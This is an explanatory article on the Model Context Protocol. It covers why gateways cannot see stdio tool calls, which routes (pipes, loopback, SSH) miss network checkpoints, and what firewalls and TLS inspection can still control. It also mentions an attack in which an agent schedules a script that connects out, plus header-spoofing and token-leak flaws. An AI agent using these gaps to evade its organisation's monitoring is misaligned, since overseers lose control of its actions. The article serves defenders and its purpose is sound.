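# Why network gateways cannot see local MCP tool servers, and how those servers can be routed through one

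## What are a stdio tool server and an agent gateway?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use outside programs. An assistant can use it to read a spreadsheet on someone's laptop or open a ticket in a company's issue tracker. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects.

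Many of the programs that AI applications reach through MCP run on the user's own computer. The AI application starts such a program and exchanges messages with it over standard input and standard output ("stdio"), the text streams that an operating system gives to the programs it runs. A program that offers tools this way is a stdio tool server. An agent gateway is an intermediary that receives an AI application's requests to its tools and can log, change, allow or refuse each one. Gateways commonly do this by reading web requests. Messages to a stdio server are never sent as web requests, so a company can run a strict gateway and still have no record of what an assistant did with the files on an employee's laptop.

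### Hosts, clients, servers and tool calls

In MCP, the host is the application the user interacts with, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The host creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and each client talks only to its own server. The server is the program that offers tools, which are named operations, each with a description and a schema for its arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls this program a server wherever it runs, so a server may be a small script on a laptop that no other machine can reach.

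Two example stdio servers, a files server and an issue server, differ in what they access. The files server reads the folders that a user names when setting it up, and MCP's maintainers publish a real server of this kind. The issue server turns each tool call into a request to an issue tracker's web API. It identifies its user to the tracker with a token, a secret string that it reads from its environment (the set of named values that a program receives when it starts).

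The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a convention for writing requests and responses as JSON text. MCP's creators, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, took it from the Language Server Protocol, which code editors use to communicate with programs that analyse source code. In an April 2025 Latent Space interview, *The Creators of Model Context Protocol*, they called the choice uncontroversial because the message format made no difference to what they wanted to invent.

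A client usually begins with a `tools/list` request, and the server responds with its tools. The host merges the lists from all its servers and shows them to the language model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request. For the files server it could look like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "/Users/ana/Documents/budget.txt"}}}
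```

The server reads the file and responds:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Rent 1,200"}],
            "isError": false}}
```

The `id` ties the response to its request. In the 28 July 2026 version of the protocol, a real request also carries a `_meta` field with the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A checkpoint most needs the tool's name and arguments, which are enough for it to allow `read_file` on one folder and refuse it on another.

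*Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes two kinds of error. A server responds to an unknown tool or a malformed request with a JSON-RPC error. If the tool exists but fails while running, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. Clients should pass a failed result to the model so that it can adjust, but passing on a JSON-RPC error is optional. A checkpoint that refuses a call is therefore more likely to get its reason to the model if it returns the refusal as a failed result under the call's original `id`.

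### Two transports, two kinds of server entry

A transport is the means of carrying these messages. MCP has two standard transports, stdio and Streamable HTTP, and according to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview*, a message means the same thing on both. On stdio, the client launches the server as a child process, and each message is one line of text on the server's standard input or output. On Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message to the server's single web address as an HTTP POST, the kind of web request a browser makes when it submits a form.

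The user or an administrator settles the matter in the host's configuration, where each server has an entry. An entry gives either a command to run or an address to contact. VIPS's *Creativity · MCP*, a teaching page, sets the two kinds next to each other in one file, much like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
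               "/Users/ana/Documents"]
    },
    "wiki": {
      "url": "https://wiki.example.com/mcp"
    }
  }
}
```

For `files`, the host runs `npx`, a utility that fetches a JavaScript package and executes it, and a new process appears on Ana's laptop with Ana's permissions. For `wiki`, the host starts nothing. Its client opens a web connection to a server that somebody else keeps running. (A program on the laptop can listen for HTTP as well, so "local" and "stdio" overlap without meaning quite the same thing.)

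The issue server needs one more field, `env`, which holds the token. In the format that MyMCPTools gives for Claude Desktop, its entry would be:

```json
"issues": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "example-issue-server"],
  "env": {"TRACKER_TOKEN": "secret-value"}
}
```

This entry looks like the one for the files server, and the host treats both the same way. The only difference is that the issue server must then contact the tracker over the network to do its work.

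### Why stdio came first, and why developers still choose it

MCP grew out of Soria Parra's frustration at copying code and documents in and out of Anthropic's chat application by hand, as he recalled in Stack Overflow's podcast interview *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026). The sources he wanted to reach included his own machine's file system. The earliest version of the protocol worked only locally, with the application calling a program and exchanging data with it over standard input and output. In MLOps Community's *What an Anthropic Engineer Thinks About MCP* (2026), he said it was "a very natural thing" to think of a server as a program one can always interact with.

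The Model Context Protocol's designers started with stdio, but its first public specification also defined an HTTP transport, though it recommended that clients support stdio whenever possible. Working software supported stdio first. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced local server support in Claude Desktop, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new open protocol lets AI systems tap into any data source* reported that MCP worked only with local connections for the time being. In a short blog note on launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described servers as processes that the app runs and then communicates with over standard input and output. A speaker at Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* recalled that the remote transport came with no authentication.

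Demand for remote servers grew later, according to two maintainers of the transports (Van Gent and Smith, 2025, *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports*), and it reshaped the protocol. Early MCP kept a session open between client and server, which suited one application and one local process. Sessions became a problem once companies ran many copies of a server behind a load balancer (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*), so the July 2026 version dropped sessions but kept stdio.

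Developers have practical reasons to keep using stdio. A stdio server opens no network port for its messages, so nobody else on the network can connect to it that way. Developers also don't have to build a login. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) states that stdio servers should not follow MCP's login procedure for HTTP and should take their credentials from the environment, as the issue server does. Soria Parra explained that a person who runs a program on their own computer has already given it full access, so a login between the two adds little.

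The files server also runs locally because the files are on the laptop, and a remote server would need some other way to reach them. The host starts and stops the process, so the user doesn't have to install a service or remember to stop one. Model Context Protocol's *Connect local servers* explains that Claude Desktop starts its configured servers whenever the user opens the application. A client shuts a server down by closing its input stream, and forces it to exit if that fails.

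Model Context Protocol Community's *MCP Transports Pros/Cons* (2025), an unofficial working-group note, also lists drawbacks of stdio, including its lack of built-in access control and of ready-made tools for capturing the stream. These gaps matter little to a developer on their own machine, but they are harder for an employer to accept, because the program with "full access" may be one that an employee has just downloaded from a public registry. Soria Parra compared this risk to that of any other software package that might carry malicious code. He advised IT departments to keep a list of trusted servers and verify each one by its hash, a short fingerprint of the program's contents.

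### What organisations want from a gateway

A list of approved programs controls only what may run, so controlling individual calls is left to a gateway. Soria Parra said that people at Anthropic built proxies for MCP quite early, mostly to combine several servers or to handle keys in one place, and that the pattern later became known as an "MCP gateway". He saw no need to put gateways into the protocol, just as HTTP has no rules for the firewalls and load balancers companies set up around it.

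Gateways vary as a result. In *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols*, Gaikwad (2026) surveyed twelve gateways and proxies and found no two that an operator could swap without changing the configuration of clients or servers. The paper is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and he chose the twelve for convenience, but it is still a good guide to what such products do.

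An organisation usually first wants an inventory that shows, in one place, which tools its agents can reach. With that inventory, it can set permissions for each tool, so that an agent may search the issue tracker but not delete a project from it. It also wants a log of the calls and the decisions on them, and it wants to keep credentials off laptops. Gaikwad recommends that the gateway hold the keys and add them to each request, so that the client never has them. The issue server's token, by contrast, is stored in a configuration file.

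Organisations may also want a person to approve risky calls. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent. Under MCP's rules for tools, a human "should" always be able to deny a call, but this is a recommendation, and each host's developers decide how their confirmation prompts work. A gateway could hold a call until somebody approves it, using the same process for every host that sends its calls there.

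Gateways take several forms, which differ mainly in how a call comes to pass through them.

| Form | How a tool call gets there | Who usually sets it up |
|---|---|---|
| Server address set in the client | The server entry holds the gateway's address in place of the real server's | Whoever controls the host's configuration |
| Forward proxy | A proxy setting sends the host's web requests through the gateway, while the entry keeps the real server's address | The user or the IT department |
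| Transparent proxy | Routing rules divert the connection, with no setting in the host | The network's operator |
| Sidecar | The gateway runs right beside one server and takes all of that server's traffic | The server's operator |
| Program on the user's machine | The host starts the program or connects to it locally | The user or the IT department |

Gaikwad uses "forward proxy" more broadly than the table does, which takes its meaning from ordinary web proxies. He applies the term to any MCP-aware gateway that the client's operator runs and the client knowingly sends requests to, which covers part of the table's top row. He found no finished product that worked as a sidecar.

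A transparent proxy can intercept HTTP traffic without any change to the host's configuration, apart from a trusted certificate if it is to read encrypted requests. That would suit a company that does not trust its users' settings, but Gaikwad restricts this kind of proxy to HTTP because transports such as stdio "have no network path to intercept". A forward proxy has the same limit. Changing the server's address is not enough by itself either, because the host's configuration entry for a stdio server has no address. A program on the user's machine can intercept the messages instead. It may be a bridge to a network gateway, a launcher that wraps the server, or the software that runs the server in a container.

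Computer security has had a demanding standard for judging whether any of these is good enough since 1972, when James Anderson described a reference monitor in a planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a mechanism that allows or denies every attempt by a program to reach a resource. Anderson required that every access invoke the mechanism, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, gave the name "complete mediation" to the principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. A gateway that correctly checks each call it receives still falls short of this principle if Ana's assistant reads `budget.txt` through a files server whose calls never reach the gateway.

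## Why does a network gateway never receive a stdio tool call?

When Ana's assistant reads `budget.txt`, the client and the files server exchange two lines of text through memory that the laptop's operating system manages. The text never crosses the network, so a gateway there doesn't receive it.

### One call to the files server, step by step

The host has to set up a channel before it can send anything. On Linux and macOS it does so roughly as follows (Windows has its own calls for the same job):

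1. The host requests a two-ended channel for each stream from the kernel, the core of the operating system. For each channel the kernel returns two file descriptors, the small numbers by which a program refers to an open file or stream.
2. The host creates a child process, which starts with copies of those descriptors.
3. The child attaches its end of one channel to descriptor 0, which programs use as standard input, and its end of another to descriptor 1, standard output.
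4. The child loads `npx`, the command in Ana's server entry. `npx` starts the files server, which inherits the same two streams.
5. The client writes the call to its end of the input channel, as one line of JSON.
6. The server reads up to the line break, opens `budget.txt` and writes one line of JSON to standard output.
7. The client reads that line.

In full, the line that the client writes in step 5 is:

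```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"read_file","arguments":{"path":"/Users/ana/Documents/budget.txt"},"_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28","io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{}}}}
```

The response comes back as a single line too. Under the July 2026 rules, a server must reject a request that lacks either of the two `_meta` fields above. The same version of Model Context Protocol removed the opening handshake, so a tool call can be the first thing a client writes. (The maintainers still recommend sending a `server/discover` request first, in case the server is an older one.)

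According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, the server may write only MCP messages to standard output. Log text goes to standard error. All calls to a server share one channel, and a client can send a second request before receiving a response to the first, so only the `id` shows which response belongs to which request.

The kernel copies the bytes from the sending program into a buffer in its own memory, then copies them out when the receiving program reads them. For a pipe on Linux, the buffer holds 64 KiB by default. According to Node.js' *Child process*, a child that fills it has to wait until the parent reads some of the data, so a long file crosses in pieces. By default, MCP's official TypeScript library also closes the connection if a single message exceeds 10 MB.

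To call the `wiki` server, the host looks up the IP address of `wiki.example.com` in the domain name system (DNS), connects to a port at that address and sets up encryption with TLS, the protocol behind `https`. The kernel divides the data into packets, picks a route for them and passes them to the network card. A company can intervene at any of these points. A call to the files server involves none of these steps. The host already holds a descriptor for its end of the channel, so it needs no name, address or port to find the server. The kernel picks no route, and there is no TLS session because the message never leaves the machine.

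### Pipes and socket pairs

Developers usually call these channels pipes, after the Unix mechanism that moves bytes one way from a writer to a reader, but some hosts use a pair of sockets instead. Programs also use sockets for network connections, so readers may reasonably ask whether a gateway could reach the messages that way.

Glasser (2012), in *Node 0.8 breaks use of /dev/stdin in child processes*, reported that Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, created real pipes in version 0.6 but socket pairs in version 0.8. He noticed the change because child processes on Linux could no longer open their own input as `/dev/stdin`. The text editor Neovim later had the same problem with libuv, the library that handles input and output for Node.js. According to a code comment in Neovim's *fix(shell): ceci n'est pas une pipe*, the "create pipe" option can only make socket pairs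 as of libuv 1.51.

The stdio client in Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK (V2)* works only in Node.js, so a host built on it probably sends Ana's line through a socket pair on Linux or macOS, even though the Node.js documentation refers to pipes. Python's asyncio library once used a socket pair for a child process's standard input, but Hamsen and Tikhonov restricted that to IBM's AIX operating system in *bpo-46364*.

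The socket pair doesn't make the messages visible to a gateway, because it belongs to the Unix domain family, which connects programs on the same machine without the Internet Protocol. The kernel moves the bytes straight from one socket to the other and creates no IP packets, so a firewall has nothing to match, and a capture tool listening on every network interface records nothing. The socket pair matters only to someone tracing the messages on the laptop itself.

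### What each form of gateway depends on

Each form of gateway depends on some event to bring it a tool call. When the server entry holds the gateway's address, that event is the client connecting to it. The files server's entry has no address to change. If Ana added the gateway's address to the arguments, the files server would treat it as another folder name. She could replace the entry with a `url` that points to the gateway, and her client would send its calls there. But the host would no longer start the files server, and a gateway on another machine can't access her documents. Something on the laptop would still have to run the server and relay its messages.

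A forward proxy relies on software to send it web requests. An IT department can set environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which many HTTP libraries read before they open a connection. If the variable is set, the library connects to the proxy and tells it which server to reach. This is a convention among HTTP libraries, and the kernel doesn't enforce it. When the client writes to the files server's standard input, it makes no web request, so no code reads the variable. A proxy setting in the operating system's control panel has the same limit.

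The variables could still affect web requests that a server makes itself, such as the issue server's requests to the tracker, but the variables may not reach the server. By default, MCP's official Python and TypeScript libraries pass a new server only the environment variables that the libraries' developers consider safe to inherit. An administrator who sets a proxy for Ana's whole account may therefore also need to set it in the `env` field of the server entry.

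A transparent proxy relies on a router or firewall to divert packets by their destination, but the call to the files server creates no packets. A company VPN that carries "all traffic" from the laptop also misses the call, because it carries only network packets. DNS filters act before a connection is made, but they miss the call too because the host doesn't look up a name.

A sidecar receives connections to one server's port, but a stdio server has no port for its messages. Putting the two in the same group in Kubernetes, a system for running containers, doesn't help. They then share a network address and can reach each other's ports, but they don't share standard input and output. Only a program on the laptop can access the stream.

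### The same call over Streamable HTTP

MCP's maintainers have made HTTP calls easier for gateways to handle. If the files server ran on another machine and used Streamable HTTP, Ana's client would send the same call like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: files.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer <access-token>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
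Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_file

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"read_file","arguments":{"path":"/Users/ana/Documents/budget.txt"},"_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28","io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{}}}}
```

The JSON is the same as the line sent over stdio. The lines above it are HTTP headers, three of which repeat information from the JSON. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires `Mcp-Method` on every request and `Mcp-Name` on every tool call, so that equipment between the client and server can route and inspect requests without parsing the body.

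The requirement comes from SEP-2243, a Model Context Protocol proposal. Before it, a gateway had to parse the whole JSON body to identify which tool a client was calling. The proposal lists ten web application firewalls that can already act on headers, along with all the major load balancers and 9 of 11 popular rate limiters. A company can now block a tool by name with equipment it may already own. The equipment still has to decrypt the connection first, because TLS encrypts the headers as well as the body.

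A gateway needs the path to limit `read_file` to one folder, but the required headers don't include the tool's arguments. The server's developer can mark the `path` argument in the tool's schema, and clients must then copy it into a header such as `Mcp-Param-Path`. If the path has an accented letter, the client sends it in Base64, a way of writing any data in plain characters, and the gateway has to decode it before comparing folders. If the developer hasn't marked the argument, the gateway has to read the path from the request body.

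Copying information into headers also creates a risk, since the copy can differ from the original. A malicious client could put `read_file` in the header and `write_file` in the body. The gateway might then check the header while the server acts on the body. Any server that processes the body must compare the two and reject a mismatch. A gateway that reads only headers relies on the server behind it to make this comparison, but servers built for older versions of the protocol don't have to. The maintainers advise gateways whose rules depend on the headers to reject requests that use those versions.

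Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote in its July release announcement that gateways could authorise calls directly on these headers, but SEP-2243 forbids intermediaries from treating header values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions. Following SEP-2243 is safer for a gateway that has to refuse dangerous calls. The gateway can use the headers to sort traffic and refuse calls quickly, but it should also check the body before allowing a risky call.

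According to the specification, stdio has "no header layer." The method, the tool's name and its arguments appear only in the JSON, and a stdio client may ignore a developer's request to copy an argument into a header. A gateway rule that looks for `Mcp-Name: write_file` therefore can't match a stdio call until a program converts the message into an HTTP request and adds the header. A checkpoint on the stdio stream is simpler in one respect, because it reads the same JSON as the server and doesn't have to compare it with a copy in the headers.

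Cancelling a call also works differently. Over HTTP, each request has its own response, and if that response is a stream, closing the stream cancels the call. Over stdio, all calls share one channel, so the client has to send a separate message with the `id` of the call it wants to cancel.

### Why the call carries no login

The HTTP version of Ana's call has one more header that matters to a gateway, `Authorization`. It holds the access token Ana's client obtained when she logged in. MCP doesn't require servers to use logins, but where they follow its authorization rules, the client must send the token with every request, and the server must check that the token was meant for it. The server can answer with status 401 if the token is missing or invalid, and with 403 if the token doesn't permit the operation. It may also offer different tools to different users based on the token. A gateway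 can use the same header to link each call to a person.

The Model Context Protocol exempts stdio servers from these rules. The files server runs with the permissions of Ana's account and needs no credentials. The issue server reads its token from its environment, and the token never appears in the messages between the server and the client.

Nothing in a stdio call therefore identifies Ana. The client may add its own name and version under `_meta`, but the protocol doesn't verify them, and the specification advises against using them for security decisions. A checkpoint with a copy of every line would still have to get the user's identity elsewhere, for instance from the account that runs the process.

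*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stdio server as inside the same trust boundary as its host, and an HTTP server as a network service that needs the protections of any web application. The researchers found 7,973 live remote servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices, and 40.55% of them offered their tools without any authentication. Most of the unauthenticated servers they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records. An operator who moves a stdio server to HTTP can therefore require a login, but has to set it up.

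### HTTP calls that miss the gateway

It would be easy to conclude that a gateway receives every call that uses HTTP. The call also has to go by way of the gateway, and that depends on addresses and routes. Five arrangements show how the two conditions can come apart:

| Server and how the client reaches it | Is the call an HTTP request? | Does it reach a gateway elsewhere on the network? |
|---|---|---|
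| Files server over stdio | No | No |
| Files server over HTTP at the laptop's own address, 127.0.0.1 | Yes | No |
| Server on another machine, started through SSH | No | The packets may pass through it, but only as encrypted SSH traffic |
| Wiki server, with the wiki's address in the entry | Yes | Only if a proxy setting or a routing rule sends it there |
| Wiki server, with the gateway's address in the entry | Yes | Yes |

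SSH is a program for running commands on another machine over an encrypted connection. If a server entry gives `ssh` as its command, the client still uses stdio to talk to a local process, and SSH carries the lines across the network. MCP's developers also point out that the same line-by-line format works over a plain TCP connection, the kind that underlies most web traffic. So a tool call can cross the company's network in a form that an HTTP gateway can't interpret.

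The server at 127.0.0.1 is the harder case, because its calls look exactly like the ones that gateways handle. Suppose Ana runs a version of the files server that listens for HTTP at `http://127.0.0.1:8080/mcp`. This is a loopback address, which always refers to the computer using it. Her client sends a POST request with all the required headers. The kernel puts the request into IP packets and delivers them to the same laptop through a virtual network interface. The packets never reach the network card, so no router or firewall elsewhere can divert them.

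The specification recommends that local HTTP servers listen only on loopback, which keeps out connections from other machines on the same network. A server that listens on all of the laptop's addresses may accept them. Loopback doesn't block requests from web pages that Ana opens, because her browser runs on the laptop too, so servers must also check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website a browser's request came from.

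Sending the call to a forward proxy on another machine doesn't work either. The proxy would receive a request for 127.0.0.1 and look for the files server on its own machine. Many proxy configurations exempt loopback addresses for this reason. If Ana puts the remote gateway's address in her server entry, her client contacts the gateway, but the gateway still can't reach port 8080 on her laptop. She would have to set up a tunnel, or let the server listen on an address that other machines can reach and give up the protection of loopback.

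A gateway that runs on the laptop avoids all of this. Ana's server entry would hold the gateway's local address, and the gateway would forward permitted calls to port 8080. Unlike a stdio server, the files server already accepts HTTP, so it needs no translation between transports. But it would still listen on its port, so any other program on the laptop could call it directly unless it required a login.

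## What does the network still show when a stdio server acts?

The messages between a client and a stdio server stay on the laptop, but the server may open its own network connections. The issue server, for example, can't open a ticket without contacting the tracker. Gerstenhaber and Johnson wrote in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* that local stdio servers "never generate network traffic". This is true of the tool calls and usually of the files server, but not of the issue server.

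### Reading a file, opening a ticket, fetching a package

The files server makes no connection when it reads `budget.txt`, so a firewall has nothing to record. (If Ana's folder is on a network drive, opening the file does create traffic, but it looks like any other program reading the drive.)

The budget may still leave the laptop by another route, because the host passes the server's response to the language model. If the model runs in the cloud, the text travels over the host's encrypted connection to the model's provider. A company that decrypts this connection may find tool descriptions, calls and results in it, but they would be part of the host's conversation with the model, in whatever format the provider uses. If the model runs on the laptop, there is no such connection to decrypt.

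The issue server behaves differently. Suppose Ana asks for a ticket about a login page that times out. Her client writes this line to the server's standard input (the `_meta` field is left out here):

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":8,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"create_issue","arguments":{"title":"Login page times out"}}}
```

The server looks up the tracker's address, opens a TLS connection and sends a web request with the token from its environment:

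```http
POST /api/issues HTTP/1.1
Host: tracker.example.com
Authorization: Bearer secret-value
Content-Type: application/json

{"title": "Login page times out"}
```

Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, described the same sequence for Trello, a task-tracking service. Claude Desktop called a tool named `create_card`, and the local server added its credentials and sent `POST /1/cards` to Trello. On the network this is an ordinary connection to a web service. (Some stdio programs relay calls to a remote MCP server instead, and their outbound requests are themselves MCP messages.)

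A server can also leave a trace before it handles any call. Ana's entry for the files server runs `npx`, which may have to download the package first. Docker's *Policies*, a guide to network rules for sandboxed agents, lists `npmjs.org` as the host needed to install JavaScript packages, and `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` as the hosts for Python ones. The local version of GitHub's MCP server comes as a container image from `ghcr.io`, according to GitHub (2026).

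This download may be the only time the files server shows up on the network, but download records make a poor inventory of servers. On later starts, `npx` may find a copy in its cache and download nothing, and a colleague can pass the program on as a file. Developers also fetch other packages from the same registries, and a download doesn't prove that anybody ran the server.

### What can an observer read?

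A company learns more from the issue server's connection if it uses TLS inspection, in which a proxy decrypts the traffic, reads it and encrypts it again before passing it on. The issue server has to trust the proxy's certificate, or the connection fails. The table compares what the company sees without inspection, with inspection, and with an MCP gateway that receives the tool call itself. A stdio server's tool calls reach a gateway only through one of the arrangements that put a checkpoint in the path.

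| | Network without TLS inspection | Network with TLS inspection | MCP gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | The tracker's name (usually) and IP address | The full web address, including the path | The MCP server, but not the addresses that the server contacts |
| API method | No | Yes, such as `POST /api/issues` | No |
| Tool name | No | No, though an observer can sometimes guess it | Yes |
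| Arguments | No, only the amount of data | Only what the server copies into the API request | Yes |
| Tool description | No | No | Yes, when the client lists the tools |
| Requesting agent | Only the laptop's network address | The token, and sometimes a client name that nobody has verified | The user, if the client logs in, and the client's unverified name |
| Returned text | No, only the amount of data | The tracker's response to the server | The text that the server returns to the client |

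The gateway also misses some activity. It would see the `create_issue` call and the ticket's title, but if the server also sent a copy of the ticket to an unknown address, only network traffic would show it.

The destination is visible without TLS inspection because a TLS client normally names the server it is connecting to in its first message, before encryption begins. The DNS lookup and the IP address can also reveal it. *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, a blog post, extracted the names `api.anthropic.com` and `docs.mcp.cloudflare.com` from a coding agent's traffic without decrypting it.

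This may change, because *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets a standard for encrypting the name as well. Both ends have to support it. Soon after publication, Feisty Duck's *ECH is done but can we make it work* reported that the major browsers did, but that Cloudflare was the only server-side supporter. OpenSSL, the encryption library most web servers use, announced support in March 2026 (OpenSSL, 2026), but Feisty Duck expected adoption on servers to take longer. The issue server connects through its own HTTP library rather than a browser, so that library would need to support the standard too. For now, a company can expect to see the tracker's name in most cases.

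Inspection reveals a lot more, but the gateway still sees an API request rather than a tool call. Cloudflare's gateway recognises MCP traffic by the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header, as Gerstenhaber and Johnson explain. The issue server's request to the tracker has no such header because it isn't an MCP message. The request would therefore appear in the company's log of web requests but not in its dashboard of MCP activity.

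The text returned to the client can also differ from what a proxy sees. Mastouri and colleagues give the example of a tool from Bright Data, a web-scraping company. The server fetches a page through the company's API, then uses a language model to turn it into structured JSON. A proxy between the server and the API would see the page, while the client receives the JSON. Such processing is uncommon. Mastouri and colleagues found that 80 of the 87 servers that relied entirely on a vendor's API did little more than forward requests and responses.

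### Why can't an API request be traced to a tool call?

Suppose the proxy's log shows `POST /api/issues` at 10:42, and an investigator wants to know which tool call caused it. The request has no field that identifies the call. The call's `id` and tool name were in the stdio message, and MCP doesn't require the server to copy them into its requests to other services.

The investigator could guess the tool from the API operation, meaning the method and path. Mastouri and colleagues matched 968 tools from 42 servers to the operations behind them and found that 869 (89.8%) used exactly one, so the request is often easy to predict from the tool. Guessing the tool from the request is less certain, because 136 of the 1,013 operations served more than one tool, with an average of 2.37 tools each. These figures are approximate, since a language model did most of the matching. On a sample that the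 researchers had matched by hand, the model's matches were exactly right for 78% of tools.

Matching tool calls to requests by time has problems too. A server that caches responses may handle a call without making any request, and one that waits for a slow job may make dozens. HTTP libraries often keep a connection open and reuse it, so without TLS inspection an observer can't count the requests.

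The effect of a call can also come much later, from a different program. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent writes a script and schedules it to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler later starts the script, which connects to the attacker's machine. By then the agent may have exited, and the connection looks like an isolated event. *AgentSight* (2025) notes more generally that tools that log an agent's own activity miss what happens outside its process, while tools that watch the operating system lack the context to distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one.

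A shared token makes attribution harder. The tracker's records may show that somebody used Ana's token, but the same token could be in Claude Desktop's configuration, Visual Studio Code's configuration and an old script of hers, all of which can send an identical request. GitHub's instructions for its MCP server explain how to store one token for several hosts to reuse, but also recommend separate tokens for different projects and environments. A token that only the issue server holds would narrow the search to that server. It still wouldn't identify the call, or show whether Ana asked for the ticket or the model decided on it alone.

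Some servers send information that can help identify the client or agent. Source code for GitHub's server, reproduced by the MCP directory Glama, puts the client's name and version in the `User-Agent` header of its API requests. An inspecting proxy can read this header, but any program can send the same one. The code also takes the name from the `initialize` request, which the July 2026 version of MCP removed. On Cloudflare's internal servers, a component called WriteGuard adds the agent's identity to the changes it allows. Cloudflare can do this because it controls the servers' code, but an employer can't count on a package that Ana found in a public registry to do the same.

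### How much outbound traffic should a company expect?

Mastouri and colleagues provide the best available count of servers that resemble the issue server. They started from Anthropic's catalogue of official MCP servers on 31 July 2025 and selected 116 whose vendors publish a REST API, a common style of web API in which each request applies an HTTP method to an address. They traced each tool through the source code to the first outside service it contacted. They left out two servers because their tool lists depend on each user's settings.

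Of the remaining 114 servers, 87 relied on the vendor's REST API for every tool and another 14 for some tools, a combined 88.6%. Among the 87, 44 supported only stdio and 35 supported several transports, usually including stdio. Even when a gateway can't see these servers' tool calls, nearly every tool ends in a web request that leaves the server. A company can log the request's destination if the laptop's traffic passes through equipment it controls.

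The 89% applies only to MCP servers with a public REST API behind them and at least ten stars on GitHub. The API requirement excluded about two in five of the working repositories in the catalogue. It would also have excluded the files server, which has no vendor API.

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications from a public marketplace and found network functions in 1,438 of them, or 56%. This is a rough guide to outbound traffic, because the scan also counted functions that open a port for incoming connections, and it skipped third-party libraries, which may contain the code for a server's web requests. The scan didn't run the programs, so it couldn't show how often they used the network.

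The two studies suggest that outbound traffic is common, but even complete records of it would lack detail. The median server among the 87 offers 18 tools, and typically all of them contact the same vendor, so a log entry with that vendor's name could come from any of the 18. The 13 servers without a REST API can also produce network traffic. Some connect to databases, and others use GraphQL, a style of web API that normally sends every operation to one address. The path of a GraphQL request therefore reveals very little, and an inspecting proxy has to read the body to identify the operation.

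### What can a network control still do?

A firewall can block a destination without any support for MCP. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* describes a flaw in Microsoft's MCP server for its Azure cloud, patched in March 2026, that let an attacker replace the identifier of a cloud resource with a malicious web address. The server then sent a request to that address with its own access token attached. A rule that let the server contact only the services it needed would have blocked that request. Microsoft lists open outbound access among the risks it watches for in MCP servers and uses network policies to limit it.

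The files server is an even easier case, because it should make no network connections. InfoQ recommends an alert when a server approved for searching files starts making requests to unknown domains. On a laptop, though, the firewall sees only that the machine made a connection, and it would need software on the laptop to identify the files server as the source.

A company also has to check that its rules apply to the server. GitHub warns that the firewall for its Copilot cloud agent covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers. An administrator could carefully choose which domains the firewall allows and still leave the issue server able to contact any address.

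Blocking the tracker's domain company-wide would also stop any of Ana's colleagues who use the tracker in their browsers. Allowing a domain can permit too much. Docker warns that a rule permitting `github.com` permits any content on it, including pages that an attacker could use to receive stolen data. The proxy built into Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar limit because it checks the requested hostname but doesn't decrypt the traffic.

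With TLS inspection, a company can write narrower rules. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a mode in OpenAI's coding agent that allows only the HTTP methods meant for reading, such as GET, and blocks POST and DELETE. The same rule would let the assistant look up tickets through the issue server but not create them. It would also block Bright Data's scraping tool, which only reads web pages but uses POST to request them.

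Such rules govern API operations, which don't correspond one-to-one with tools. GitGuardian, a security company, has an MCP tool called `manage_incident` that can assign, resolve, ignore or reopen an incident, each through a different operation. A proxy could block "ignore" and allow "resolve", which is finer control than allowing or blocking the whole tool. But if two tools use the same operation, the proxy can't allow one and block the other. It would also block the same request from a script unrelated to any agent.

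A proxy built for one service can check the operation being requested. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Git that checks whether the agent is pushing code only to the permitted branch, then adds the real access token. Somebody has to write and maintain such a proxy for each service, and the proxy still has no information about which tool requested the operation.

To allow one tool and refuse another, a company needs a control that filters by tool name. GitHub's server has a built-in `--tools` setting that limits it to the tools on a list. Only 23 of the 87 servers in the study by Mastouri and colleagues had any such option, and whoever can edit the server entry can usually change the setting.

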